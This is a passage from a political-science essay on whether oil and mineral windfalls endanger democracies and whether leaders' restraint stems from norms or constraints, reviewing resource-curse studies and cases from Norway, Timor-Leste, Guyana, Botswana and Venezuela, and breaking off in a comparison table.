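The best available evidence may be what leaders say in private when they consider staying in office. The constraint account looks right if they give up after working out that too few regiments would support them, and the norm account looks right if somebody raises the idea and the others are appalled before anyone has considered whether it would work. The failed attempts in South Korea in 2024 and Brazil in 2022 produced a lot of testimony because they ended in court, but there is much less from leaders who drop the idea early.

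Private talk can mislead in both directions. An officer who thinks a coup is wrong may tell the president that it won't work, because that argument is more likely to persuade a president without scruples. An officer who only fears prison has good reason to tell a court afterwards that they refused on principle. Glaucon similarly expects that people who hear somebody declined to use the ring would privately think the person a fool but praise the decision to one another, because each is afraid of being wronged. If nobody ever raised the idea of a coup, the silence is consistent with either a norm or a constraint.

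Restraint by a leader who could not have been stopped would be closer to Plato's test. But *p* is the leader's own estimate of the odds, and historians know much more about the army's real loyalties than the leader did. A president who could easily have won may have left because the generals seemed unreliable. Age, illness, a comfortable retirement or fear of foreign sanctions could also explain a departure that looks noble. Selection is also a problem, because the few leaders we remember for giving up secure power are weak evidence of how a typical politician would behave.

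Leaders' behavior after enforcement weakens is easier to observe. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) argues that forbearance between American parties over electoral rules rests on deterrence. As long as the law lets each party hurt the other about equally, both hold back because they expect retaliation. If one party can do more damage than it would suffer, the threat of retaliation no longer restrains it.

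Helmke and colleagues argue that this has happened in the United States. The law forbids states to target voters explicitly by party or race, but it allows gerrymandering, which reduces the influence of urban voters, and voter ID laws, which make voting harder for minorities and poorer people. Once these groups had sorted heavily into the Democratic Party, a formally neutral constitution gave Republicans more legal ways to tilt elections and less reason to fear retaliation. In state-level data, the parties' strategies diverged along with their legal opportunities.

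If politicians had practised forbearance on principle, they should have continued to do so after their rivals lost the power to retaliate. The American evidence therefore favours deterrence, though not conclusively. Politics also became more polarised over the same decades, which raised the stakes of losing and may have changed what politicians thought was acceptable. Helmke and colleagues say they are not trying to rule out every other explanation. Their evidence also concerns legal tactics, and a party that draws unfair districts might still leave office after losing.

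A change in conduct after enforcement weakens can also reflect the end of a conditional norm, one that people follow only while they expect others to. In 2016, Senate Republicans refused to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. Levitsky and Ziblatt describe this as an extraordinary case of norm breaking, but Ingham notes that Senate Democrats had earlier blocked an unprecedented number of President Bush's judicial nominees. By 2016 senators may no longer have expected one another to give nominees a prompt hearing, so there was arguably no norm left to break. The refusal could reflect a loss of scruples, a loss of trust in the other side, or a calculation that voters wouldn't punish it.

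One could also compare leaders who faced the same constraints. If one president tried to subvert an election and the previous president didn't, despite having the same constitution, army and courts, the difference presumably lies in what the two wanted or believed. This would be some evidence that motives matter, but presidents aren't chosen at random. Parties may choose a ruthless candidate because they have noticed that the courts or the army have become easier to control.

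Citizens face the same problem when they try to infer one another's motives. When an official does something legal that looks doubtful, some citizens object and others accept it. Ingham's example is the federal indictment of Donald Trump for trying to overturn the 2020 election. Someone who sincerely thinks the evidence was too weak sees others approve of the indictment. Those others may have judged the evidence differently, or they may not care about the rule of law when it protects an opponent. They behave the same way in either case, and Ingham expects many observers to assume the worse motive. Those observers then become less willing to resist a real abuse of power, because they doubt that enough others would join them. Uncertainty about whether other people hold a norm can therefore weaken a constraint, even if nobody's values have changed.

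A windfall is of limited use for telling a norm from a constraint, because it mainly changes the size of the prize. Caselli and Tesei find that windfalls have no effect on existing democracies on average, but in their model this means only that those countries stayed below their thresholds, which either a low Θ or a low δ could explain.

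## What happens on average when democracies receive windfalls

It would help to know whether Norway was unusual in staying democratic, whatever the cause. Researchers have compared countries with and without resource wealth for more than two decades, mostly studying oil and looking for the resource curse. Most of the debate has been about autocracies, and researchers now largely agree that oil helps their rulers survive. In established democracies they usually find little or no effect, and anyone arguing from Norway's example would want to rely on that finding.

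### The dispute over the resource curse

Oil states might be undemocratic for reasons older than their oil, such as a weak state or a history of conquest. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to remove such differences by comparing each country with its own past, using data on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006. They measured each country's oil income per head and its score on the Polity scale, a widely used measure of democracy that runs from hereditary monarchy to consolidated democracy. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100.

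One study found no resource curse. In its main model, an extra $1,000 of oil income per head was associated with slightly more democracy, rising to about 0.6 of a point on the study's democracy scale in the long run. Plots of the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals showed resource wealth and democracy moving in opposite directions in eight countries and together in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

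Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that the plots have no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil democratised much more. They also thought most of the two centuries uninformative, because no country produced $100 worth of oil per head (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. The nationalisations that gave governments the rent came later still. According to one estimate the paper cites, they raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

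Splitting the period around 1980 changes the results, much as it did in Ross's comparison of oil states with other states. The table gives the yearly chance of a transition to democracy, using two thresholds for what counts as an oil producer.

| Period | Under $100 of oil per head | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

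The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With the break in 1980, Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers the Polity score by one point over five years. With the break in 1984, the estimated drop is 4.7 points. But the direction doesn't depend on the exact year, and Lall (2017), who used a statistical method to fill in missing data, also supported their conclusion. Ross cites a meta-analysis by Ahmadov that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy.

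Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Haber and Menaldo's approach is best at detecting the effects of year-to-year changes in oil income, whereas most proponents of the resource curse are concerned with countries that have had a lot of it for a long time. Ross reports that Prichard and colleagues (2014), who had better data on what governments actually receive from resources, found weak links with autocracy for short-term changes in that revenue and much stronger ones for its level. One good year may not be enough for an autocrat, or an elected leader with similar ambitions, to build a patronage network or fill a sovereign wealth fund.

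### Democracies and the missing effect

These estimates pool autocracies with democracies. Andersen and Ross say this is the wrong way to model oil, because other research finds that oil keeps autocracies in place and has no average effect on democracies. Pooling therefore understates the harm in autocracies, and a negative average across both groups is not evidence that oil endangers a democracy like Norway.

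In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) estimated how a country's resource dependence in one year affected its chance of being a democracy the next, allowing the effect to differ between democracies and non-democracies. They measured windfalls by resource dependence, which is income from oil, gas, coal and metals divided by GDP. They classified each country as a democracy or not in each year. Their data cover 166 countries between 1816 and 2006, though the data on resources other than oil begin in 1901.

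If *q* is the chance of being a democracy next year and *s* is the resource share of GDP, written as a fraction, their estimates are

- for an autocracy: log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = −5.13*s* + other factors
- for a democracy: log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = −0.25*s* + other factors

The other factors include income, growth and civil war. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% reduces an autocracy's chance of becoming democratic the next year by 24%, and doubling it from 25% to 50% reduces it by 72%. In democracies, the effects are tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

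This is the most direct test of the claim the Norway argument depends on, and the result supports that claim. But the test is fairly weak, because democracies collapsed only 72 times in the data. Few of those collapses can have involved large resource incomes, since few democracies had them.

Caselli and Tesei reached a similar result by counting a rise in the world price of a country's main export commodity as a windfall. They used prices because a government can influence how much oil its country pumps, so oil production may partly reflect politics, whereas most countries can't influence the world price of what they export. Democracies did not respond to these windfalls. Autocracies became more autocratic, except for the most entrenched ones, which hardly changed. Short-term changes such as price movements tend to show weak effects, so this method might miss a slow effect in democracies.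 But it did detect a response in autocracies, which makes the contrast between the two harder to dismiss.

A third approach is to study countries one at a time. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) uses synthetic controls, weighted averages of other countries chosen to resemble the country of interest before some event. The synthetic India, for instance, is 52% Japan and 43% Costa Rica. If the real country then diverges from its synthetic control by more than countries without the event diverge from theirs, the event is the likely cause.

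Across 12 developing countries, democracy was 8% lower on average than in the countries' synthetic versions. Cameroon scored −4 on the original Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, while its synthetic version scored 6. Only India and Colombia had been highly democratic beforehand, and neither showed a significant effect.

This evidence comes from only two countries, and the stakes were small in both. Resource rents had averaged 2.3% of GDP in India and 6.6% in Colombia. Malaysia, which was also fairly democratic beforehand, was dropped because no combination of other countries matched it well. The timing of the shock is also odd. Masi and Ricciuti date it to the peak of oil discoveries, after which new finds become rarer, and they expect incumbents to shut out rivals to keep what is left. This isn't obviously a test of what sudden wealth does, though it may be a good way to study fights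 over a dwindling resource.

Researchers disagree about oil's effect on democracies more than these three studies suggest. According to Ross, some find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a smaller group finds that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poor ones with weak institutions. If the smaller group is right, the average effect could be near zero because these opposite effects cancel out. That would be consistent with the Norway commenter's claim, which was only about rich democracies.

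Survival may also be too coarse a measure. Ross describes seven studies of local politics in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States that all found windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, federal transfers that resembled windfalls also led to less educated candidates for mayor, and in India, high mineral prices led to more victories by politicians with criminal records. Voters may simply have liked what the money bought, and none of this is a seizure of power. But backsliding usually starts with an incumbent becoming harder to beat, and a dataset that classifies each country as a democracy or an autocracy would show no change.

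### Doubts about the whole literature

Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the evidence for a resource curse is much weaker than the number of studies suggests. Researchers have used the term to mean democracies becoming less democratic, autocracies lasting longer, and regimes of any kind becoming more stable, and evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others. Better measures of oil wealth have made much of the early work obsolete, and very few recent studies deal convincingly with the possibility that politics affects oil as well as the other way round.

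In their own analysis, the curse appears almost only in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that the small states on the peninsula's eastern shore create survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from sampling only cases that lasted. After correcting for it, they find no evidence of a political resource curse. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in Africa and Southeast Asia have had mixed histories. They suggest that oil may even have helped new democracies take hold in some regions.

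If Smith and Waldner are right, oil is less dangerous to democracy than most people in the field believe. But that also makes the survival of Norway's democracy less impressive, because withstanding something fairly harmless doesn't show that a democracy is robust.

Reverse causation is a particular worry when studying democracies. Ross notes that rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do. Companies avoid places where they expect war or expropriation. Ross uses this to defend the idea of a resource curse, because if troubled countries produce less oil than their geology would allow, the curse should be harder to detect. The same reasoning applies to the null result. If companies drill most where they expect stable government, democracies with a lot of oil will tend to be those that would have lasted anyway, and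 their survival could conceal some harm.

### Rich democracies that struck oil

Most of the countries in these datasets were never like Norway. The relevant comparison for the Norway argument is with countries that were already rich and democratic when they began receiving a large resource income. The commenter in 2025 knew of one such country. Wiens and colleagues name Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States as democracies whose institutions were in place before they found huge oil reserves. The Netherlands also belongs on the list because of its gas, and Australia because of its iron ore, coal and gas.

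The United States is a doubtful member because it grew rich while producing oil, which it began doing in 1859, and because for much of that time most Black citizens in the South could not vote. Canada is less doubtful. Resource revenue helped to build its economy too, but it was a prosperous democracy by 1947, when drillers struck the Leduc field in Alberta. The Netherlands found the Groningen gas field in 1959, Britain began producing North Sea oil in 1975, and Australia's largest recent mining boom started in the early 2000s. Excluding the United States, the group has five members, including Norway, and all five are still democracies.

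Their windfalls were modest, however:

- **Norway.** Resource income averaged 7.3% of GDP in the data that Wiens and colleagues used, and was higher in some years.
- **The Netherlands.** At the peak in the mid-1980s, gas brought the government roughly 5% of GDP.
- **Britain.** Oil and gas brought the government a little over 3% of GDP at about the same time.
- **Canada.** Oil and gas extraction makes up roughly a twentieth of the economy.
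- **Australia.** Mining made up roughly a tenth of the economy in the early 2010s.

The Canadian and Australian figures include wages and ordinary profits, so the rents were smaller than these figures. No plausible adjustment would bring any of the five figures close to 95%.

Five cases provide more evidence than one, but less than five independent cases would. All five countries are constitutional monarchies with parliamentary governments and democratic allies, so anything they have in common could explain why they survived. In Przeworski and Limongi's count, rich democracies without windfalls hardly ever collapsed either, so the five survivors look much like other rich democracies. We would expect this if windfalls had no effect, but also if they made collapse somewhat more likely, because it would still be rare.

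The five have had about 250 years of democracy between them since their windfalls began, which is too few to rule out a large increase in the risk of collapse. As a rough calculation, suppose a rich democracy normally has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year. If windfalls make no difference, the chance of seeing no collapse in 250 years is about 78%. If windfalls make collapse five times as likely, the chance is still about 29%, and if they make it ten times as likely, 8%. So the record is good evidence that modest windfalls don't usually destroy rich democracies, but it can't show that they are harmless.

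Including poorer democracies would enlarge the group and add cases with larger windfalls, such as Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela, but it would mean dropping the condition the commenter insisted on.

### Why the null result does not reach 95%

Wiens and colleagues attribute their result to constraints that were in place before the money arrived, in line with Wiens's bargaining model. But the study doesn't measure those constraints separately. It assumes that democracies have more of them than autocracies and uses regime type as a proxy. Someone who favors the norm account could relabel the same variable "democratic norms" without changing any estimate. The estimates show that resource wealth has different effects in democracies and autocracies, but not which feature of democracies explains the difference. Wiens and colleagues call for more direct measures of the limits on leaders' control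 of revenue.

No democracy in their sample averaged more than Norway's 7.3%, and every country that averaged 25% or more was an autocracy. They calculated almost no effect for a democracy with a share of 25%, but this is an extrapolation, and they warn that it does "not apply to any actual democracy".

Extending the formula to 95% anyway shows how much the answer could vary. For an average democracy with a resource share of 5%, the model puts the risk of breakdown at about 1% a year. Raising the share to 95% increases the risk only to about 1.25%. This small increase would favor the Norway argument, but the estimate is very uncertain. If the estimates for democracies and autocracies are roughly independent, the published standard errors imply that the coefficient for democracies could be anywhere between about −2.9 and +2.4. That range makes little difference to the risk at a share of 7%,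 but at 95% the risk ranges from about 0.1% a year at the low end to about 12% at the high end. A democracy facing a 12% risk each year could expect to last around eight years.

This range is probably too narrow, because it assumes that each extra percentage point of resource income has the same effect on the log odds. When rents are 7% of GDP, people's work still produces most of the income, and most public money can come from taxing it, but neither is true at 95%. Somewhere in between, the government stops needing its taxpayers, and the data don't show whether that happens gradually or at a particular point.

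The absence of democracies with very high shares is hard to interpret as well. Extreme dependence may prevent or destroy democracy, or, as Smith and Waldner would say, the pattern may owe a lot to the history of one region, where large oil reserves happened to lie under small monarchies. A Norway at 95% would be in serious trouble if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, we have no evidence about how it would fare.

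If resource income is harmful only above a threshold, as in Caselli and Tesei's model, the existing evidence is even less useful as a guide. In a regression, a country just short of its threshold would look the same as one far below it, and adding more such countries to the sample would not show how close any of them was to its threshold.

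## Norway, Timor-Leste, Guyana, Botswana and Venezuela

We have to look at what happened in particular countries when a government lost an election while it still controlled the oil or diamond money to tell which democracies were never in danger and which narrowly escaped. Of the five countries, only Norway was a rich democracy before its windfall, as the Norway commenter's claim requires. The other four are worth studying because they had weaker institutions, relied more on the money, or had leaders who tried to stay in power after losing an election.

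### Norway

When drillers found the Ekofisk oil field in 1969, Norwegian governments had answered to parliament since 1884 and all adults had been able to vote since 1913, interrupted only by the German occupation. Norway was less rich than people tend to remember. Mehlum and colleagues point out that its income per head stayed below Denmark's and Sweden's until the early 1980s, though all three were rich by world standards.

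Norway's windfall is now much larger than the average of 7.3% of GDP in Wiens and colleagues' data. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026), GDP was 5,518 billion kroner in 2025, of which the mainland economy produced 4,400 billion. Most of the remaining fifth came from petroleum, and the rest from ocean shipping. Oil and gas made up 57% of Norway's goods exports that year, according to The Star's *Norway grapples with economy's dependence on oil and gas* (2026).

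The Norwegian state takes most of the profit from petroleum. It taxes oil companies at a marginal rate of 78%, owns direct stakes in the fields, and holds 67% of the shares in the oil company Equinor, according to *The government's revenues*, a page on the official site Norwegian Petroleum. In 2025 petroleum brought in 693 billion kroner, or 30% of the state's revenue, and taxes from the mainland economy 1,416 billion, or 62%.

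Norway puts its petroleum money into a fund worth about 2.3 trillion US dollars. A spending rule from 2001 lets governments withdraw each year roughly what they expect the fund to earn after inflation. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* gives that expected return as 3%, down from 4% originally, and reports that fund money pays for just over a quarter of the budget. For 2027 the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion kroner, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026).

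The rule is a guideline rather than a statute, so a government with a majority could drop it at any time, but governments of both sides have broadly kept to it. Norms could explain this restraint, since no court enforces it, but so could political self-interest. Voters and rival parties would notice if a government emptied the fund, and Mehlum and colleagues offer a further explanation based on turnover in office. They count 15 changes of cabinet between 1970 and 2011, 13 of which moved power between the social democrats and the centre-right. Politicians who expect to be out of office soon have reason to agree on oil policy with their opponents, who could otherwise overturn it. Przeworski's explanation of why election losers wait is similar.

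Power was at stake in each of those 13 changes, and as far as anyone knows, no outgoing government considered staying. Mehlum and colleagues describe several obstacles that a government trying to stay would have faced. Under proportional representation, a governing majority needs the support of about half the voters. Where each district elects one member, a quarter can be enough, because a party can win a majority with half the votes in half the districts. Unions had branches inside the oil companies and could report mismanagement.

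Oil didn't make Norwegians less useful to the state. The share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, mainly because many more women took paid work, helped by public childcare. According to Statistics Norway's *high and declining surplus*, taxes and social contributions, excluding petroleum taxes, were still just over 40% of mainland GDP in 2025.

The state could do without those taxes for longer than the revenue shares suggest. In 2025, petroleum revenue plus the fund's interest and dividends came to about 1,137 billion kroner, or 54% of state spending. A government that stopped collecting all other revenue could cover the gap from the fund for about twenty years. But for most of the oil era, no government had this option. The fund received its first deposit in 1996, and its value has more than doubled since the start of 2020. It also invests only abroad,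 so foreign governments could freeze its assets if someone seized power in Oslo.

Someone who seized power in Norway and gained access to its oil fund would still have needed Norwegians' work, so Norway's experience doesn't show whether politicians would obey the rules without that constraint.

### Timor-Leste

Timor-Leste, a small country north of Australia, comes closer to the commenter's imagined Norway, at least in its public finances. Oil revenue has averaged 40% of GDP since 2001. From 2008 to 2022, withdrawals from the country's petroleum fund paid for an average of 85% of state spending, so the government hardly needed its citizens' taxes.

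Timor-Leste had no democratic past to rely on. Indonesia occupied the territory from 1975 to 1999, and roughly 200,000 people died out of a population of less than a million. V-Dem, a research project that rates how democratic countries are, gives it 0.09 for 1999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The country became independent in 2002, when the oil money was already on its way, and by 2021 its rating had risen to almost 0.7.

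Timor-Leste's democracy nearly failed in 2006. A conflict between soldiers from the east and the west grew into riots that drove 150,000 people from their homes and brought down the government of Fretilin, the largest party to come out of the independence movement. Fretilin went into opposition after the 2007 election. Control of the government and the oil money changed hands peacefully again after the elections of 2017, 2018 and 2023.

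In *Ballots over Barrels*, the political scientists Swenson and Schmoll (2026) attribute Timor-Leste's democracy to leaders who believed in it and had the public's respect, an independence movement whose make-up led those leaders to choose inclusive institutions, and help from outsiders. The movement's make-up mattered because no party dominated. Fretilin won the most votes in 2001 but not enough to write the constitution alone, so the parties settled on a parliamentary system with proportional representation.

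Only the leaders' belief in democracy counts as a norm here. Strong rivals, each with its own claim to have won independence, are a constraint on a party, and so are foreign troops in the capital on a government. The 2007 handover is weak evidence for the norm account, because even a Fretilin leader without scruples would probably have left office. The army had just split, and international peacekeepers had returned in 2006 and stayed until 2012.

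The period after the peacekeepers left is more informative. In 2015 Xanana Gusmão, the former resistance leader, resigned as prime minister in favour of a member of Fretilin, and the two largest parties governed together, controlling the oil money and facing almost no opposition. They could have gone on dividing the money indefinitely, but in 2017 they went back to competing for votes. In 2018 Fretilin lost office to a coalition under Gusmão and accepted the result. Commitment to democracy would explain this well, but so would ordinary rivalry, if each party expected to do better alone than by sharing and didn't trust the other to keep sharing.

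Direct evidence of commitment is harder to interpret. V-Dem's experts gave Fretilin 3.23 out of 4 for its commitment to political pluralism at the 2001 and 2007 elections, higher than the 2.92 they gave the US Republican Party for 2018. But they made these ratings around 2020, knowing that Fretilin had accepted defeat, so the measure is circular in the same way as the Latin American scores. Resistance leaders had also promised a multiparty democracy while seeking foreign support against Indonesia, when they had little to lose by making the promise. They had more to lose by keeping it once they had oil, and many liberation movements elsewhere did not keep theirs.

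How governments spent the money may also have kept the peace. A 2005 law set the sustainable level of withdrawals at 3% of petroleum wealth a year, but governments have exceeded it every year since 2009 except 2013. Since at least 2010 they have spent more on payments to veterans of the independence struggle than on all health care. These payments resemble those in the version of Fearon's model where rulers pay the people strong enough to remove them, except that in Timor-Leste the payments have outlasted several governments. Swenson and Schmoll note that democracy grew stronger during the years of overspending.

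Timor-Leste gives little support to the satiation argument. In 2014, 42% of the population lived in poverty, and a defeated minister presumably had few lucrative careers to fall back on. The case is good evidence that a state can fund itself almost entirely from rents for two decades without its politicians ending democracy, but much weaker evidence about why democracy survived, because norms, evenly matched rivals and foreign help were all present.

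### Guyana

In Guyana, the incumbents lost an election just as the oil money began to arrive, and they tried to stay in power. ExxonMobil announced a huge offshore discovery in May 2015, and production began in late 2019. The country has about 800,000 people. Its GDP per head has tripled since production began and, according to Swenson and Schmoll, is on course to overtake that of the United States in 2026, adjusted for prices. Oil already provides over 37% of government revenue and 92% of exports.

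Guyana was a fragile democracy when it discovered oil. The People's National Congress (PNC), which draws most of its support from Afro-Guyanese voters, ended an earlier democracy in 1968 and ruled until 1992. The People's Progressive Party (PPP), whose supporters are mostly Indo-Guyanese, then governed until 2015. V-Dem's rating of Guyana at the time of the discovery was about the same as Botswana's in 1967 and well below Norway's in the late 1960s.

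The crisis developed as follows:

1. In December 2018 the PNC-led government of President David Granger lost a vote of no confidence by a single vote. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government delayed it for over a year.
2. In March 2020 the PPP narrowly won the election. People aligned with the government then altered the count in the most populous district so that Granger would win.
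3. A recount confirmed the PPP's victory, but Granger still refused to concede.
4. The Caribbean Court of Justice, Guyana's final court of appeal, ruled against the government. Caribbean governments, the Organization of American States, Britain, Canada and the United States pressed Granger to go, and Washington imposed travel bans on individuals it held responsible.
5. In August 2020, five months after the election, Granger left and the PPP's Irfaan Ali became president.

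The constraint account fits this sequence closely. The incumbents weren't satiated, and scruples didn't stop them from holding on to power. They left after refusing to go had begun to harm them personally. In the notation from the Norwegian case, foreign governments raised *C* and probably lowered *p*, since a government that nobody recognises will struggle to sell oil. Some of this enforcement may have depended on norms, because the judges and foreign ministers who opposed the incumbents gained little from doing so.

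Foreign enforcement lasts only as long as foreign governments want to provide it. Swenson and Schmoll think it is deeply unclear whether the second Trump administration would support Guyanese democracy in another crisis or prefer an autocrat who was more useful to it.

They blame the crisis on winner-take-all rules and the two main parties' weak commitment to democracy, not on oil. Guyana elects its parliament by proportional representation, but the presidency goes to whichever list wins the most votes, even without a majority. The winner controls the security forces and public media and faces few checks. Since most people vote along ethnic lines, a party that loses has reason to fear it will be out of power for a long time. When in opposition or about to lose office, both parties have promised to change the rules, but neither has done so in government.

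Their case rests on documents, Guyana's history and 11 interviews. The People's National Congress rigged elections long before anyone found oil, and it rejected its defeats in 1997 and 2001. In 2014 a president from the People's Progressive Party suspended parliament to avoid a vote of no confidence. A former auditor general told them that "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same".

This is persuasive about where the problem began, but less so about whether oil made it worse. In 1997 and 2001 the PNC was in opposition, and boycotting parliament in opposition is different from staying in government after losing. The closer comparison is 1992, when a PNC government lost an election and left. The same party refused to leave in 2020, with a vast income due in the next presidential term. Much else had changed in 28 years, so the comparison can't prove that oil made the difference,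 but the party's change in behaviour is what we would expect if a larger *B* tempts people with weak scruples.

Swenson and Schmoll also argue that the usual effects of oil are missing. Police spending has grown more slowly than the total budget, and public employment rose only from 22% of the workforce in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021. The employment figures end little more than a year after production began, which is too early to rule out that patronage is building up slowly.

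The September 2025 election was less contentious. Ali won again and the PPP increased its majority. A new party overtook the PNC-led alliance for second place by promising ordinary people more of the oil money. Its leader is a wealthy businessman whom the United States had sanctioned for bribery and tax evasion. Because the PPP won, the election did not show whether a PPP government would leave office after losing.

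### Botswana

Botswana, then one of the poorest countries in the world, was also holding competitive elections when prospectors found its first major diamond deposit in 1967, a year after independence. The government took over mineral rights from the country's tribes that same year. The first big mine turned out to be on the land of the Bangwato, President Seretse Khama's own people, so he had given up a claim that his group could have made.

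For the next 57 years we couldn't know whether Botswana was a democracy in the full sense, because the Botswana Democratic Party never lost. Przeworski and his co-authors counted it as a dictatorship in their data for this reason.

Botswana's ruling party suffered its first defeat on 30 October 2024, winning 4 of 61 elected seats after taking 38 of 57 in 2019. President Mokgweetsi Masisi didn't demand a recount or go to court. He conceded two days after the vote, before officials had finished counting, and Duma Boko of the Umbrella for Democratic Change took office the same day.

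A concession this fast suggests that the party's leaders had accepted in advance that they might have to leave office. It is some evidence for the norm account, since the party had run a diamond state for nearly six decades and had far longer to win over the army and civil service than Guyana's PNC had after 2015. The size of the defeat weakens that evidence, because a party that has lost almost every district can't plausibly claim to have won and would have had to rule against most of the country.

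Winning office also brought control of less diamond money than before. Diamonds normally provide about a third of Botswana's government revenue and some 80% of its exports. Demand collapsed after 2022, and in the first half of 2024 the sales of Debswana, the state's joint venture with the mining company De Beers, were about half those of a year earlier. The economy contracted in 2024, and voters blamed the government. The ruling party therefore lost office during a diamond slump, which is a much easier test of its willingness to accept defeat than a boom would be. The timing fits the finding by Bidner and colleagues that elections in sub-Saharan Africa became more competitive after export prices fell.

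Earlier departures are better evidence of how leaders behaved when diamonds sold well. Festus Mogae left the presidency in 2008 and Ian Khama, Seretse Khama's son, left in 2018, both on reaching the ten-year limit. Ian Khama had once commanded the army, so he probably had a better chance of staying than most presidents. He soon fell out with his successor and backed the opposition, so a lack of interest in politics doesn't explain his departure. But both men handed over to a colleague from their own party, which had its own reasons to enforce the limit, since other members were waiting for their turn.

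Botswana also casts doubt on the part of the Guyana diagnosis that blames winner-take-all rules. Each district in Botswana elects one member, and the party with a majority in parliament chooses the president. In 2024 the opposition won the presidency with about 37% of the vote, while the governing party got 30% of the vote but only four seats. These rules are at least as winner-take-all as Guyana's, yet the governing party left office at once. Such rules may be dangerous only where voters divide along ethnic lines and the losing side expects to keep losing.

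### Venezuela

Venezuela is the clearest example of a long-lived democracy that depended on oil rents and later collapsed. It became a major oil exporter in the 1920s under a military dictator. Its first attempt at democracy lasted three years and ended in a coup in 1948. The second began in 1958, when the main parties agreed in the Pact of Punto Fijo to respect election results and to share government posts whoever won.

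Oil provided most of the Venezuelan government's revenue in the 1960s and 1970s, and more than four fifths in 1974, after the world price had quadrupled. The ruling party lost the presidential election of December 1968 by less than one percentage point and handed over power the following March. This was a harder test than Botswana's, because the government could easily have claimed fraud with such a narrow margin. Perhaps its leaders had learned to value democracy under the dictatorship of the 1950s, as Argentina's elites seem to have done later. But the Punto Fijo pact also promised losers a share of the posts and another chance to win, which gave politicians a reason to leave office even if they didn't value democracy.

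Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil helped Venezuela's democracy to last. In his model, resource rents make control of the state more valuable, which tempts people to seize it. But they also let a government spend money on the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from elections and less reason to support a coup. The second effect is stronger where private wealth is very unequal and the economy doesn't depend too heavily on the resource. Dunning thinks Venezuela met these conditions, and that its democracy became unstable when oil income fell in the 1980s and 1990s and the parties could no longer avoid a conflict over who would pay.

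Dunning's explanation is mostly about *B*. Wealthy Venezuelans had little to gain from ending democracy while oil revenue kept their taxes low. Their restraint required neither scruples nor fear of punishment, and it could last only as long as the money did. Dunning's explanation also gives little support to the prediction about a Norway with rents at 95% of GDP, because in the model the temptation to seize the state prevails at that level of dependence.

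The timing of the crisis fits Dunning's view. In February 1989, riots broke out over price rises and soldiers killed hundreds of people. Officers attempted two coups in 1992, and both failed because most of the armed forces stayed loyal. Hugo Chávez, who had led the first attempt, won the presidency by a large margin in December 1998, when Venezuelan oil was selling for about 10 dollars a barrel. His new constitution was in place by the end of 1999, before the oil boom began.

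The boom then made it easier for the government to remove the remaining checks on its power. From 2004 it had enough oil money to fund popular social programmes and give its supporters public jobs. In the same year it enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32. Voters abolished presidential term limits in 2009. When the opposition won the legislature in 2015, the court took away most of the legislature's powers. In the presidential election of July 2024, tally sheets that the opposition collected from most polling stations showed that Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, had lost by more than two to one. He declared victory and began another term. American forces removed him in January 2026.

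Most of this happened gradually, through courts, referendums and appointments, and citizens in Fearon's model struggle to resist gradual change together. Wiens notes that Congress had also exercised little oversight of oil spending. The presidency therefore already held much of the power Chávez needed when he took office.

In December 2002, managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company joined a general strike and cut off most of the country's oil production, which the government depended on for revenue. The government held out for about two months, dismissed some 18,000 of them, and restored production with loyal staff, soldiers and contractors, though not to its former level. It survived because it needed only enough people to restart production, and it was able to find them. An oil state's need for skilled workers constrains its government, but evidently not always enough to stop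 a determined one that has the army's support.

Norms are harder to assess in Venezuela. The parties that built its democracy in 1958 had lost the public's trust by the 1990s, and voters replaced them with Hugo Chávez, who had tried to overthrow it by force. The old leaders' commitment to democracy, however sincere, stopped mattering once they were out of office. If only a few people's beliefs count, as Dahl argued, democracy is vulnerable when those people lose power.

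### The cases side by side

Oil funds and spending rules explain little about which of these democracies lasted. Norway has kept to a spending rule that is not written into law, Timor-Leste has exceeded its spending limit almost every year, and in 2021 Guyana's new government rewrote the law on its oil fund, which the previous government had created two years earlier. All three countries have since held competitive elections. Swenson and Schmoll cite an earlier judgement that such funds "may work only when they are not needed", because the politicians bound by the rules can usually change them.

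The table lists the strongest evidence on each side. Leaders who left without resisting mostly appear under norms, and leaders who were visibly stopped appear under constraints. The table may therefore understate how often constraints worked, since some leaders may have left quietly because they expected to be stopped.

| Country | Windfall | Democracy beforehand | When power was at stake | Best evidence for norms | Best evidence for constraints |
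|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | A fifth of GDP and 30% of state revenue in 2025 | Long established | 13 transfers between left and right, 1970–2011 | Governments keep a spending rule that is not law | Frequent alternation, strong unions, taxed work |
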